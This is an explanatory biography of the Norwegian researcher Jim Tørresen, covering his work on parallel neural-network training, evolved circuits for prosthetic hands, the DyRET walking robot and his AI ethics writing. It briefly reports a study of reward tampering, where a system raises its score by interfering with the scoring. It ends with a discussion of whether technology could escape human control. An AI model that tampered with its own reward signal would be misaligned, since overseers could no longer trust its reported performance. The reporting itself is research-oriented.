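# Jim Tørresen: from evolvable hardware to robotics and AI ethics

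## Education, posts and research groups

Jim Tørresen is a Norwegian computer engineer, professor of informatics at the University of Oslo and head of its Robotics and Intelligent Systems group (ROBIN). He became known for his work on evolvable hardware, electronic circuits designed by a computer search that imitates natural selection rather than by an engineer. People outside that field are more likely to know him for his writing on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He wrote a popular book on AI in 2013 and a review of the ethics of robotics and AI in 2018, and he is a member of Norway's National Committee for Research Ethics in Science and Technology. His group's robots involve both sides of his work, because designing a machine that adapts by itself and moves around in a person's home means deciding what it may record, how fast it may move and when it must stop.

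### Career

Tørresen earned a master's degree in computer architecture in 1991 and a doctorate in 1996, both in Trondheim. Tørresen (2024) writes on his homepage, *Jim Tørresen*, that his doctorate is from the Norwegian Institute of Technology, while the University of Oslo's staff page, *Jim Tørresen*, lists the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Both are correct, because the institute, which was the engineering school of the old University of Trondheim, became part of NTNU in 1996.

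He spent one year of his doctoral work, 1993–94, at Kyoto University in Japan. After his doctorate, he designed hardware in industry for three years. At NERA Telecommunications, he worked on a digital power line carrier system, which sends data over electricity grid cables. In April 1998, he moved to Navia Aviation to work on a satellite-based landing system for aircraft. The University of Oslo hired him as associate professor in 1999, and he has been a full professor since 2006.

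His visits abroad follow his changes of subject fairly closely. ELLIIT's *Focus Period Halmstad University 2026*, a biography from a Swedish research network, lists four months at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, over two stays in 1997 and 2000, the second in its Evolvable Systems Lab. In 2010–11 he was a visiting professor in the Creative Machines Lab at Cornell University. He was general chair of two conferences in Oslo, on programmable chips in 2012 and on developmental learning and robotics in 2019.

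He returned to Kyoto as a visiting professor from September 2025 to June 2026. In November 2025 he gave the talk "How should Robot Assistants behave?" at a robot ethics symposium in Sendai that Kyushu University announced. According to his ELLIIT biography, he is still a full professor in Oslo, has published more than 300 peer-reviewed papers and is a member of the Norwegian Academy of Technological Sciences.

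### The thesis: training neural networks on many processors

Tørresen's doctoral thesis, *Parallelization of Backpropagation Training for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, examined how to divide the work of training a neural network among the processors of a large computer. He did not publish on evolvable hardware until 1997.

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

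yⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input to unit j, wᵢⱼ is the weight on that input and yⱼ is the unit's output, which is an input to the next layer. In a feed-forward network, signals run only from input to output. Training means finding weights that give the right outputs for a set of examples.

Backpropagation finds the weights by many small corrections. The program runs an example through the network and compares each final output yₖ with the target tₖ. It then computes an error term for each output unit:

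δₖ = (tₖ − yₖ) f′(sₖ)

where sₖ is the weighted sum that enters the unit and f′ is the slope of the curve at that point. Units in earlier layers have no target of their own. Their error terms come from the units they feed, weighted by the strength of each connection:

δⱼ = f′(sⱼ) Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ

The calculation runs backwards through the network, hence the name. Each weight wᵢⱼ then changes by η δⱼ xᵢ, where η is a small step size. One correction achieves very little, so the program has to go through the whole training set many times, which could take very long on the computers of the early 1990s.

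There are several ways to divide this work:

- Training set parallelism gives every processor a copy of the whole network and a share of the examples. The processors add up their weight changes, and all continue from the same new weights.
- Node parallelism gives each processor some of the units in a layer. The processors then have to exchange outputs and error terms for every example.
- Pipelining puts different layers on different processors, so that one example can pass through the second layer while the next example passes through the first.

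Dividing the examples among processors requires little communication, because the processors exchange data only when they update the weights. But when many processors work through their shares before any update, the network usually needs more passes to reach the same accuracy. A program on a single processor can correct the weights after every example, so each example benefits from the corrections before it. If eight processors cut the time for one pass to an eighth but training takes twice as many passes, the total time falls to a quarter, so training is four times faster instead of eight.

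Node parallelism avoids that loss, but a layer of 80 units cannot keep 512 processors busy if each processor must take at least one whole unit. The constant exchange of data also slows down the processors that do have work. Splitting the examples therefore suits a small network with a very large training set, while splitting the units suits a large network with few examples.

Tørresen tested this in Japan on the AP1000, a Fujitsu machine with between 16 and 1,024 processors, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. The processors are connected in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are linked. In *Exploiting multiple degrees of BP parallelism on the highly parallel computer AP1000*, Torresen, Mori and colleagues (1995) combined all three methods on 512 processors. Their main test case was NETtalk, a widely used benchmark network that learns to pronounce English text. They reached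 81 million weight updates per second and concluded that combining methods should be considered for the best performance on a large number of processors.

That figure was respectable for its time but not a record. In 1989 Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues reported 40 million weight updates per second on a Connection Machine with 64K much simpler processors. *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989) reported 900 million connections per second on NETtalk, using an experimental IBM machine with 566 processors. These results use different units and come from machines with very different raw speeds, so they do not rank the methods. Tørresen was investigating how fast a general-purpose computer like the AP1000 could train a network if the work was divided carefully.

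A second paper, *General mapping of feed-forward neural networks onto an MIMD computer* (Torresen, Nakashima and colleagues, 1995), addressed the choice of division by letting the user assign any number of processors to each of the three methods. The processors in an MIMD computer can run different instructions on different data. Contrary to a natural rule of thumb, a layout in which messages compete for the same links can be the better choice, presumably because the freedom to match the layout to the neural network outweighs the delay. Training took more iterations to converge than on a single processor, but the speed-up was still considerable.

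Engineers who train large models today use the same three divisions under newer names: data parallelism, intra-layer (or tensor) parallelism and pipeline parallelism. Researchers still study the trade-off between speed and up-to-date weights. *Asynchronous stochastic gradient descent with decoupled backpropagation and layer-wise updates* (2024) reports a scheme that runs up to 2.97 times faster than an established asynchronous method, with results close to the state of the art. Tørresen was not the source of current practice, since several groups worked on the problem at the same time and he soon moved on to other work.

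### Evolutionary algorithms and programmable chips

He moved on to the evolutionary algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidate designs. The program scores each candidate with a fitness function and selects the better ones as parents. It combines parts of two parents into a new candidate, changes a few details at random, and repeats the process for many generations. A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that encodes each design as a string, often of zeros and ones. Unlike backpropagation, evolutionary algorithms need no formula for the slope of the error. They only need a way to score designs, but they have to test a great many, most of them poor.

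A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can change after manufacture. It contains a grid of small logic blocks with wiring between them, and a file of bits, called the configuration, determines what each block computes and how the wires connect. Loading a different file produces a different circuit on the same chip. Because the configuration is a string of bits, a genetic algorithm can in principle evolve it directly.

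Several of Tørresen's long-standing collaborators come from this area. Dirk Koch worked with him on FPGAs that replace part of their circuitry while the rest keeps running. Kyrre Glette, now a professor in ROBIN, worked with him on circuits that keep evolving while in use, the subject of their 2007 paper *Improving Flexibility in On-Line Evolvable Systems by Reconfigurable Computing*. Glette later turned to robots that change shape. Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Jim Torresen* also lists joint work with Marco Platzner and Paul Kaufmann, including a 2013 comparison of evolved hardware with conventional methods for classifying electrical signals from muscles.

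The interest in hardware that changes during use led to self-aware computing. A self-aware system keeps a model of its own state and surroundings and uses it to adjust its behaviour as it runs; the term does not imply consciousness. For example, a security camera in a network might learn which neighbouring camera usually picks up a passer-by next and alert only that one. Tørresen edited the book *Self-aware Computing Systems* (2016) with Platzner, Peter Lewis, Bernhard Rinner and Xin Yao. The University of Oslo's list of Glette's publications includes a later study by Lewis, Glette, Tørresen and others of simulated agents that can change their behaviour during their lifetime. According to the study's title, this flexibility can help agents when their environment changes, "but at the cost of volatility".

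### ROBIN

ROBIN belongs to the university's Department of Informatics. According to the University of Oslo's overview *Robotics and Intelligent Systems group* (April 2024), ROBIN had about 200 bachelor's students and 60 master's students in its study programme, along with about fifteen postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. Its laboratories have 3D printers and milling machines for making robot parts, and camera systems that precisely track the movements of people and robots. The group defines a robot as something that senses with sensors, thinks with AI and acts with motors.

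The applications are unusually mixed. A project from 2016 to 2021 developed adaptive technology for mental health treatment, and related studies used wrist-worn sensors to recognise manic periods in people with bipolar disorder. A doctoral student from the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute predicted rock types from the readings of tunnel drilling machines. Ole Jakob Elle works on robot surgery at the National University Hospital. Other projects concern care robots for older people. Tørresen's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, also lists papers on delays in Wi-Fi networks and on better maps of the Moon. The methods vary less than the subjects, and are mostly neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward.

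Mats Høvin, an associate professor in the group, explores infrasound, which is too low to hear but can be felt in the body, as a way to deepen the experience of music and dance. Kai Olav Ellefsen works on learning and on the evolution of neural networks. With Tørresen and others, he developed RADAR, a system that learns when a quick reaction is enough and when to plan more slowly.

Ellefsen has also done safety research without Tørresen. In a 2023 study listed in the University of Oslo's *Publications 2012-2023*, Mathias Nilsen, Tønnes Nygaard and Ellefsen used evolutionary algorithms to study reward tampering, where a system raises its score by interfering with the scoring instead of doing its task. Evolutionary algorithms are as vulnerable to this as any other method that optimizes a score.

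Tørresen has also collaborated on ethics with Xin Yao and Diana Saplacan Lindblom. Yao, known for research on evolutionary computation, has taught tutorials with him on the ethical risks of computational intelligence. Saplacan Lindblom studies how patients, older people and health workers view care robots.

### RITMO, music and dance

Tørresen also leads research as a principal investigator at RITMO, the university's Centre for Interdisciplinary Studies in Rhythm, Time and Motion. RITMO is a Norwegian Centre of Excellence, funded from 2017 to 2027, that brings together musicology, psychology, computer science and robotics to study how people and machines perceive and produce rhythm. One of its four research clusters covers interaction and robotics. Research there extends beyond music. In one study, researchers tested whether machine learning can tell elite rowers from others.

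Tørresen worked on a drumming robot, ZRob, with the music researchers Alexander Refsum Jensenius and Rolf Inge Godøy and the doctoral student Mojtaba Karbasi. A human drummer plays a double stroke in one movement, letting the stick bounce off the drum and fall again while controlling the bounce through the grip. ZRob has a flexible joint for the same purpose, and the group used reinforcement learning to teach it to drum. Part of the skill therefore comes from the mechanics of the arm rather than the program, an idea also found in the group's work on robot bodies.

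Charles Martin and Tørresen built a system that predicts what a musician will do next, which a University of Oslo project page lists under the name "mixture density recurrent neural networks". A recurrent network keeps information from earlier steps, so it can use what the musician has just played. If a player might equally well go up or down, a network that gives a single best guess tends to predict something in between, which no player would choose. A mixture density network instead gives a set of probability curves, one around each likely continuation, and the program picks from these.

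Benedikte Wallace worked with Martin, Tørresen and Kristian Nymoen to apply neural networks to dance. They recorded dancers improvising, published the motion data and trained networks to generate new movement. Realism was the initial target. By 2024 the four had published a paper on the creative potential of glitches in AI-generated dance, movements that a measure of realism would count as errors.

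## Evolution as a design method for circuits and robots

### Evolvable hardware and its scaling problem

Evolvable hardware applies an evolutionary algorithm to circuits, and a fitness function scores each candidate by its outputs. Kaufmann, Glette and colleagues (2013), in *Classification of Electromyographic Signals*, trace the idea to two 1993 publications, one by Hugo de Garis and one by Tetsuya Higuchi's group. Tørresen visited Higuchi's laboratory in 2000. Successful applications include image filters, data compression for printers and the shape of a spacecraft antenna.

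Most evolved circuits have been small, because a larger circuit needs a longer string of bits to describe it. A string of n bits can describe 2ⁿ circuits, so ten bits allow 1,024 circuits and 1,000 bits allow about 10³⁰¹. A genetic algorithm does not have to try them all, but it needs more generations as the string grows. ROBIN's *EHW*, a page on the group's wiki, gives this growth in the search as the reason only small circuits had been evolved so far.

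The same page lists four remedies: dividing the genetic algorithm, compressing the string, using more complex building blocks, and dividing the application. Tørresen chose the last. His method, increased complexity evolution, first evolves small subcircuits for parts of the task and then evolves how they are combined. Six subcircuits of 1,000 bits each, evolved together, would need a 6,000-bit string with 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Evolving them one at a time takes six searches of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities each, which is far fewer in total.

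To use this method, somebody has to know how to divide the task and define a fitness function for each part before the whole system exists. Parts that score well separately may still work badly together. Tørresen introduced the method in 1998 for character recognition and later applied it to images of roads. In both cases it needed substantially fewer generations than evolving the whole system at once.

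### The prosthetic-hand controller

A harder test was a controller for an artificial hand, which Tørresen describes in *Evolving Both Hardware Subsystems and the Selection of Variants of Such*. A prosthesis can respond to the electrical signals that muscles in the remaining part of the arm produce when the user tenses them. Prostheses at the time normally offered only two motions, opening and closing the hand. Users had to train, often for a long time, to produce signals that a fixed controller could recognise. Tørresen wanted a controller that would adapt to the user and recognise six motions: opening and closing the hand, and bending and rotating the wrist in either direction.

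The data came from a Japanese researcher, Isamu Kajitani, who had recorded a person without a hand. Such recordings are difficult to classify because nobody can see which motion the person is making. Each recording covered one second of muscle activity on four channels. Four bits encoded the strength of each channel, so each recording became a 16-bit vector. The training set had 300 vectors, 50 for each motion, and the test set had another 300.

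The circuit has a separate branch for each motion, and a signal passes through each branch as follows:

1. An AND-OR unit receives the 16 bits and their inverses, 32 lines in total. It has 32 AND gates, which output 1 only if all their inputs are 1, followed by 32 OR gates, which output 1 if any input is 1.
2. A selector lets some of the 32 outputs through and blocks the others.
3. A counter adds up the 1s that get through.

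A detector at the end compares the six counters, and the hand makes the motion with the highest count.

Step 1 evolves the six AND-OR units separately. Five bits are enough to say which of 32 lines a gate input connects to, so a unit of 64 gates with three inputs each needs 64 × 3 × 5 = 960 bits. The fitness function for a unit is

F₁ = (correct outputs for its own motion) + ¼ × (correct outputs for the other motions)

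The factor of ¼ is there because only 50 of the 300 training vectors belong to the unit's own motion. A unit that always outputs 0 would be right on the other 250, so without the factor it would score well. Each unit evolved for 10,000 generations with a population of 50.

In step 2, the six units stay fixed and the selectors evolve together. Each selector has one bit for each of its 32 lines, for 192 bits in total. The fitness is now the number of training vectors that the assembled system classifies correctly. This step took 100 generations. Tørresen ran all of it in software simulation, although the resulting circuit would fit on most FPGAs.

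He also tried scoring only 16 of the 32 outputs in step 1. The other 16 OR gates then combine the trained AND gates at random. He compared this to adding noise to a signal that the circuit has already cleaned up, which should help the circuit handle new data.

| Method | Training set, average | Test set, average | Test set, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evolution | 59.3% | 36.6% | 43.7% |
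| All 32 outputs scored, after step 1 | 53.4% | 44.4% | 46.7% |
| All 32 outputs scored, after step 2 | 72.9% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| 16 outputs scored, after step 1 | 65.5% | 55.7% | 60.7% |
| 16 outputs scored, after step 2 | 73.1% | 55.1% | 67.0% |

Guessing would give about 17%. A neural network with 40 hidden units, trained on the same data, reached 88% on the training set but at best 58.8% on the test set. Tørresen concluded that the evolved architecture generalises well.

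### What the hand experiment supports

The 67% figure is the test score of the best circuit from 16 runs. Tørresen ran step 2 four times on each of four sets of units from step 1, then picked the circuit with the highest test score. Someone fitting a prosthesis has to choose a circuit before knowing how it will perform on new signals, and should expect a score closer to the average of 55.1%, which is below the network's best result. Tørresen does not report an average for the network, so the typical performance of the two methods cannot be compared fairly.

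Step 2 is also less useful than the best run suggests. In the variant with 16 scored outputs, it raised the training score by almost eight percentage points but slightly lowered the average test score, because the selectors had overfitted to the training examples. When all 32 outputs were scored, step 2 raised the test score by almost six points. Scoring fewer outputs in step 1 gained about eleven points before step 2 began.

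The poor result for direct evolution is hard to interpret because Tørresen changed the circuit as well as the search. The directly evolved circuit had a single four-input OR gate for each motion, with no counter and so no vote. After 100,000 generations it scored 59.3% on the training set, more than the divided circuit with 32 scored outputs had reached after step 1. The search therefore did not do badly on the training set, but the circuit failed on new data. A direct search for the larger voting circuit might have done better. Chance could also explain part of the differences, since there were only four runs of direct evolution and four of step 1.

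Tørresen then extended step 2 by letting the algorithm choose among the four alternative units he had for each motion while it evolved the selectors. Choosing from all four runs gave an average of 54.2%, slightly worse than before. He suspected that this was because the selector bits suit a particular unit, so a better unit can score badly when a mutation introduces it. He suggested changing the selector bits together with the unit, but had not yet tried it.

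Choosing between only two runs worked better. The two runs with the highest test scores gave an average of 59.4% and a best circuit of 64.3%. Tørresen notes that this average exceeds the network's best result, but the gap of 0.6 points is about two of the 300 test vectors, and he had used the test scores to decide which two runs to combine. A fairer comparison is with the same runs before he added the choice of units. Both averages rose, from 58.1% to 59.4% for the better pair and from 52.2% to 54.9% for the weaker pair, but these gains are small and come from four runs each.

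### Comparison with conventional classifiers

The 2013 study by Kaufmann, Tørresen and colleagues is a much stronger test of evolved circuits for prosthetic hands. It compared two newer evolved designs with four established methods: nearest neighbours, decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares a new signal with stored examples and takes the most common answer among the closest ones. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes.

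One evolved design used general logic gates and could turn useful groups of gates into reusable modules. The other, the functional unit row architecture, used comparators that check whether a signal is above or below some value. Each row of eight comparators needed only 112 bits, and the rows evolved one at a time. Both designs kept the counters and the final vote of Tørresen's controller.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest three reasons why the new designs did better than simulated reconstructions of Tørresen's circuit. The new designs split the recognition of each motion among many detectors, their building blocks can express more than two fixed layers of AND and OR gates, and they read the muscle signals at a much finer resolution than four bits.

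Three people each recorded eight motions on three days. In the most realistic test on these recordings, the classifiers were trained on two days and tested on the third. One of the three people, user 1 in the table, also recorded eleven motions in 121 sessions over three weeks. For these sessions, the classifiers were trained on the five sessions before each test. The table gives the percentage of errors on new data.

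| Method | New day, user 1 | New day, user 2 | New day, user 3 | Three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 12.4 | 40.5 | 18.3 | 10.5 |
| Decision trees | 18.0 | 48.3 | 23.2 | 17.9 |
| Neural network | 14.5 | 44.9 | 19.3 | 10.4 |
| Support vector machine | 12.1 | 45.5 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Evolved logic gates | 19.6 | 48.4 | 18.1 | 16.5 |
| Evolved comparator rows | 14.6 | 54.1 | 20.1 | 13.7 |

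The evolved circuits are usually noticeably less accurate than the best method and about as accurate as decision trees. They did worse in an easier test that mixed recordings from all three days. For user 2, the comparator rows had an error rate of 46.1%, compared with 17.3% for nearest neighbours. Kaufmann and colleagues call evolved hardware "at par with conventional techniques", but they also concede that its peak accuracy is lower, which fits the figures better.

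Their argument for evolved circuits therefore rests mainly on the hardware. A compact circuit with predictable response times suits a battery-powered prosthesis, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier has to store and search all its examples. The ability to adapt also matters, because muscle signals change over time. Support vector machines trained only on the first five sessions had an error rate of 26.2% over the three weeks, almost three times that of those that kept retraining. But the team had not yet studied how to retrain the evolved circuits efficiently, so they had yet to demonstrate this advantage.

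Kaufmann and colleagues also cite earlier research in which accuracy below 85% began to affect complex hand movements. In the three-week test, the comparator rows exceeded 85% and the evolved logic gates fell just short. Tørresen's original controller was far below that level, although its data came from a different person and were measured more crudely.

### DyRET: evolving a body as well as a gait

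ROBIN also used evolution to design robot bodies. DyRET (Dynamic Robot for Embodied Testing) is a four-legged robot weighing about five kilograms, with motors that lengthen the upper and lower segments of its legs. Lengthening the legs works like changing gear, because the foot moves faster for the same joint rotation but with less force. Tønnes Nygaard was lead author of the main DyRET studies, and his co-authors included Tørresen, Glette and Martin.

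Researchers usually evolve robots in simulation, where tests are quick, but the winning design often performs worse in reality, a problem known as the reality gap. Nygaard's team avoided it by testing every candidate on the physical robot, but this severely limited the number of tests. Each AND-OR unit in the hand controller had evolved over 10,000 generations of 50 candidates, or 500,000 evaluations. At half a minute per walk, DyRET would need almost six months of non-stop testing to match that number.

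The search therefore had to be small. Each candidate consisted of 10 numbers in the first study and 18 in the second, rather than hundreds of bits. These numbers described the path of the foot, the timing of the steps, a balancing sway and the lengths of the two leg segments. All four legs shared the same settings.

There were two fitness functions:

F_speed = distance walked / time taken

F_stability = −Σ (α · s_acc + s_ang)

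Here s_acc and s_ang measure how much the body's acceleration and orientation vary, the sum runs over three axes, and α is set to 1/50 so that both count about equally. A perfectly steady robot scores 0 for stability. Searching for speed alone favours gaits that are about to fall over, while robots that hardly move do well if only stability counts. The algorithm kept the two scores separate and searched for the best compromises, meaning candidates that no other candidate could beat on one score without scoring worse on the other.

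In the first study, *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) weakened the robot but kept its environment the same. They lowered the supply voltage from 14.8 to 12 volts, which cut the speed and torque of the joints by about 20%. When they retested five gaits that had evolved at full voltage, the fastest lost 38% of its speed. They then let body and gait evolve again at the lower voltage, with 192 evaluations for each voltage. The weakened robot matched its full-voltage performance at low and moderate speeds but could not reach the same top speed.

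On average, the robots at full voltage used 50% of the available leg extension and those at low voltage used 35%, as expected if shorter legs compensate for weak motors. The search used changes to both the gait and the body, according to *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020), the team's summary of its experiments, even though changes to the gait affect a robot's behaviour more directly. The team did not compare evolution with a random search of the same size, so the study does not show how much the evolutionary algorithm itself contributed.

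In the second study, *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2020) ran five searches on a hard carpet and five on a soft one, with 256 evaluations in each search. An operator carried the robot back to the start after every walk and could repeat a test if something went wrong, for example if the operator tripped.

Good solutions on the hard carpet used the whole range of lower-leg lengths, while only one on the soft carpet used more than 40% of the range. Walking on a soft surface takes more force, which again favours short legs. Upper-leg length differed little between the two carpets. Only robots on the hard carpet exceeded 15 metres per minute.

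The team then tested twelve of the evolved robots 20 times each on both carpets and on two new ones with a coarser texture. Performance was most similar on surfaces of similar hardness, which suggests that a robot on new ground could choose a stored design that evolved on similar ground. The measure compares how each robot performs on different surfaces, so it does not show that robots evolved on soft carpet beat the others on soft ground.

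In the third study, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in 2021, the robot went outdoors and the team replaced evolution with a faster method. For *Real-world Embodied AI Through a Morphologically Adaptive Quadruped Robot*, Nygaard and colleagues first tested 25 combinations of leg lengths on sand, gravel and concrete, which took about 90 minutes of walking. They measured the cost of transport:

COT = E / (m g d)

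where E is the energy used, m the robot's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and d the distance walked. For each combination, a simple regression model learned to predict this cost from the hardness and roughness of the ground.

No single body was best everywhere. On concrete, the robot's energy use was 23 with the legs that suited concrete and 36 with the legs that suited gravel, while on gravel it was 37 and 26. Outdoors, the robot sensed the ground, predicted which small changes in leg length would save energy and updated its model after each trial. It considered only small changes because its legs lengthen by about a millimetre per second. On a route across grass, a road and grass again, its median energy use was about 17%, 10% and 26% lower than with a fixed body.

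The fixed body had the best overall result in the indoor tests, which did not include grass. A fixed body chosen after trials on that lawn might have narrowed the gap. But the robot had never walked on grass before either, and its predictions there improved quickly.

### Tørresen's later verdict

Tørresen came to doubt that dividing problems would make evolution much more capable. In a course text, *Future Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2014), he used de Garis as an example of how ambitious plans can fail. The two had met in 1994 at de Garis's laboratory south of Kyoto, and Tørresen remembered the meeting as fascinating and slightly frightening. De Garis wanted to build brains in hardware and grew networks from cellular automata, grids of simple cells that change according to their neighbours' states.

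For this he had a machine built with 72 FPGAs. It was supposed to simulate 75 million neurons and control a robot cat. That was many more neurons than would fit on the machine at once, so it would reconfigure the chips as it ran. The project ended without demonstrating any brain function. Tørresen thought the likely causes were trouble with the complicated machine and learning methods that did not scale.

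Increased complexity evolution was meant to address the second cause. Yet in the same text Tørresen wrote that divide-and-conquer "helps only to a limited extent". He argued that researchers still had to find out how nature scales, and that more computing power would achieve little as long as nobody knew how to design the programs. He also thought engineers should choose a traditional method over a biologically inspired one if it gives better results.

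Tørresen repeated his assessment of divide-and-conquer in *A Review of Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI* (2018), but added that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was an example of progress in the right direction. Deep learning has since scaled much further than evolved circuits did, and its networks learn by backpropagation, which he studied for his doctorate.

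## His arguments about the future and ethics of AI, 2013 to 2018

### From a popular book to a journal review

In 2013 the Norwegian academic publisher Universitetsforlaget published Tørresen's book on AI for general readers in its series "hva er" ("what is"). According to the University of Oslo staff page, the book explains what AI is and which methods are most useful, and also covers the future and ethics. Tørresen later reused the book's definition of AI as software that lets technology adapt through learning, so that it senses, reasons and acts as well as possible.

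In 2014 he wrote the text on the future of AI for his University of Oslo course in biologically inspired computing. The lecture slides, *Future perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), list unemployment, too much free time, destructive uses of AI and human extinction as risks, each with a question mark. He added warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates to the later slides, *Future Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which also contain a scale of human control, from a person making every decision to a person setting only the goal.

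He submitted *A Review of Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI* in April 2017 and spoke at TEDx Oslo the following month. The review came out in January 2018. That July the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv published a popular summary of it, according to the University of Oslo's *A review paper on Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI* (2018).

Tørresen says in the review that he wrote it because prominent people were warning that AI could make humanity irrelevant, while most researchers were concerned with how to design AI systems. He thought both sides "could do well to learn from each other". He also writes that people his age are more likely than today's elderly to end up living with care robots, so "it is in our own interest to make them user friendly".

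Much of the review repeats the 2014 course text almost word for word, so its central arguments are more than three years older than its publication date.

### Ethics for engineers and for machines

*A Review of Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI* argues that engineers must foresee how their systems could do harm or how others could misuse them, and must let people inspect how the systems work. These duties are part of roboethics, a term that the Italian robot scientist Gian Marco Veruggio introduced in 2002 for the ethics of people who design, make and use robots. The paper also argues that advanced autonomous systems must weigh the ethics of their own actions. This is the subject of machine ethics, which Tørresen also calls computer ethics.

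For engineers, he passes on five recommendations from a European project of 2005:

- An operator must be able to limit the robot's autonomy.
- A password or key must prevent illegal use.
- A "black box", like the one in an aircraft, must record what the robot does.
- Each robot must have a serial number.
- Encryption must protect sensitive data.

An inspector could check all five on a finished robot. It would be much harder to check the three laws that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov proposed in 1942. Under these laws, a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. To follow them, a robot must be able to recognise harm, which is difficult. Tørresen notes that later writers considered such simple rules insufficient.

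His main case for machine ethics is a scenario from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009). Trading programs push up the price of oil, so a program that controls power generation switches to coal to keep electricity cheap. The coal plants run at full load for too long and explode, causing a power outage that triggers terror alarms at an airport, where aircraft collide. The disaster is an unintended result of different people programming the systems separately.

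Tørresen concludes that interacting systems need mechanisms that automatically limit their behaviour and alert an operator when a person should check. He also concludes that the systems must be able to evaluate the ethics of their actions before they act. The scenario supports the first conclusion better than the second. A cap on how long a coal plant may run at full load would have stopped the chain of events without any ethical reasoning. A program that weighed the ethics of burning coal would still have needed to know how all the other programs would react.

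Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson described a stronger case in 2010, a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. If the patient refuses, the robot weighs the benefit of the medicine, the harm of missing it and the patient's right to decide. It may remind the patient again later or accept the refusal, and it notifies an overseer once the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. A fixed rule would work badly because always insisting would override the patient, while always giving in could leave the patient ill.

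Following Wallach and Allen, Tørresen describes three ways to build such a machine:

- **Formal logic.** Programmers write ethical rules that the machine applies by reasoning. People can check the rules, but the rules only cover what the programmers thought of.
- **Learning from examples.** The machine learns from cases of ethical and unethical behaviour. It may handle new cases better, but it can also learn the prejudices in its examples.
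- **Simulation.** The machine predicts the consequences of several actions before it chooses one. Its choice can only be as good as its predictions.

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield used simulation to make a small humanoid robot behave according to Asimov's laws. (Winfield was the journal's editor for Tørresen's review.) Tørresen expected future systems to combine programmed rules with learning.

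Machine ethics raises a problem of responsibility, because a robot's maker may be tempted to blame the robot when one of its ethical decisions goes wrong. Tørresen lists the principles of a British research council, which hold that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. Machine ethics is compatible with this view if the robot makes only a narrow decision, such as when to contact a human or stop, as Tørresen proposed in a later tutorial, *AI Ethical challenges and considerations* (2024). A person then makes the difficult judgement, provided that somebody is available and has time to respond.

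### The rejected bank loan

Tørresen applies four criteria to software that takes over human judgement: accountability, inspectability, robustness to manipulation and predictability. He explains why they are needed with the example of a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications. A rejected applicant suspects that the reason is race. The bank answers that the program does not use race and that nobody can analyse why it made its decision. A system more open to inspection would have shown that the applicant's home address was decisive.

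Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that 80% of one ethnic group and 20% of another live in district A, where the program rejects 60% of applicants. Everyone else lives in district B, where it rejects 20%. The rejection rates for the two groups are then:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

The program rejects the first group almost twice as often without ever having received information about race. Applied to this bank, the four criteria mean the following:

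- Accountability: the bank has to answer for the rejection and cannot hide behind the program.
- Inspectability: somebody can trace the rejection to the address and correct the program.
- Robustness to manipulation: applicants and staff cannot easily trick the program, for example by entering a relative's address in district B.
- Predictability: the bank knows beforehand how the program will treat a given kind of application.

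These aims can conflict. An applicant who learns that the address was decisive also learns what to falsify next time.

Tørresen wants developers to find such effects by simulating the system, but he adds that someone must decide who runs the simulation and how thorough it should be. The choice of test also matters. Changing the applicant's race on a test application would reveal nothing, because the program never sees it. A tester who changed the address instead could show that the address counts, but not that this puts one racial group at a disadvantage. Showing that requires knowing the race of real applicants, which a bank may have avoided recording in order to be fair.

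He also points out that the criteria are harder to meet as a system becomes more complex and general. A robot is easier to predict in a small, familiar space than in new surroundings.

In the review, Tørresen credits the loan example to *Moral Machines*, but this is probably a mistake. His 2014 course text gives no source for the example. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a book chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the more likely source. It opens with almost the same case, including the bank's denial and the role of addresses, and has a very similar list of criteria. Tørresen cites the chapter elsewhere in the review, on the need for inspection.

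### Misuse or loss of control

Tørresen discusses under the heading of human extinction whether technology could escape human control. His argument is nearly identical in 2014 and 2018:

1. Almost any technology can do severe damage in the wrong hands.
2. Technology has not yet caused a global catastrophe.
3. The worst nuclear accidents came from human and mechanical failure, not from failed control systems. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators had removed too many control rods during an experiment. At Fukushima in 2011, the cooling pumps failed after an earthquake and tsunami.
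4. The damage from new technology often takes an unexpected form. Software turned out to be very useful, but it also made people vulnerable to viruses such as Melissa, which overloaded e-mail systems at Intel, Microsoft and other companies in 1999.

He concludes that misuse is "probably a far greater danger than the technology itself getting out of control".

The nuclear accidents do not support this conclusion, because nobody at either plant meant to do harm. In both cases a complex system failed badly without being misused, and the lesson Tørresen draws is that designers should build in mechanisms that prevent human error and help predict mechanical failure. Only Melissa is a case of misuse, and even that virus spread by itself once somebody had released it.

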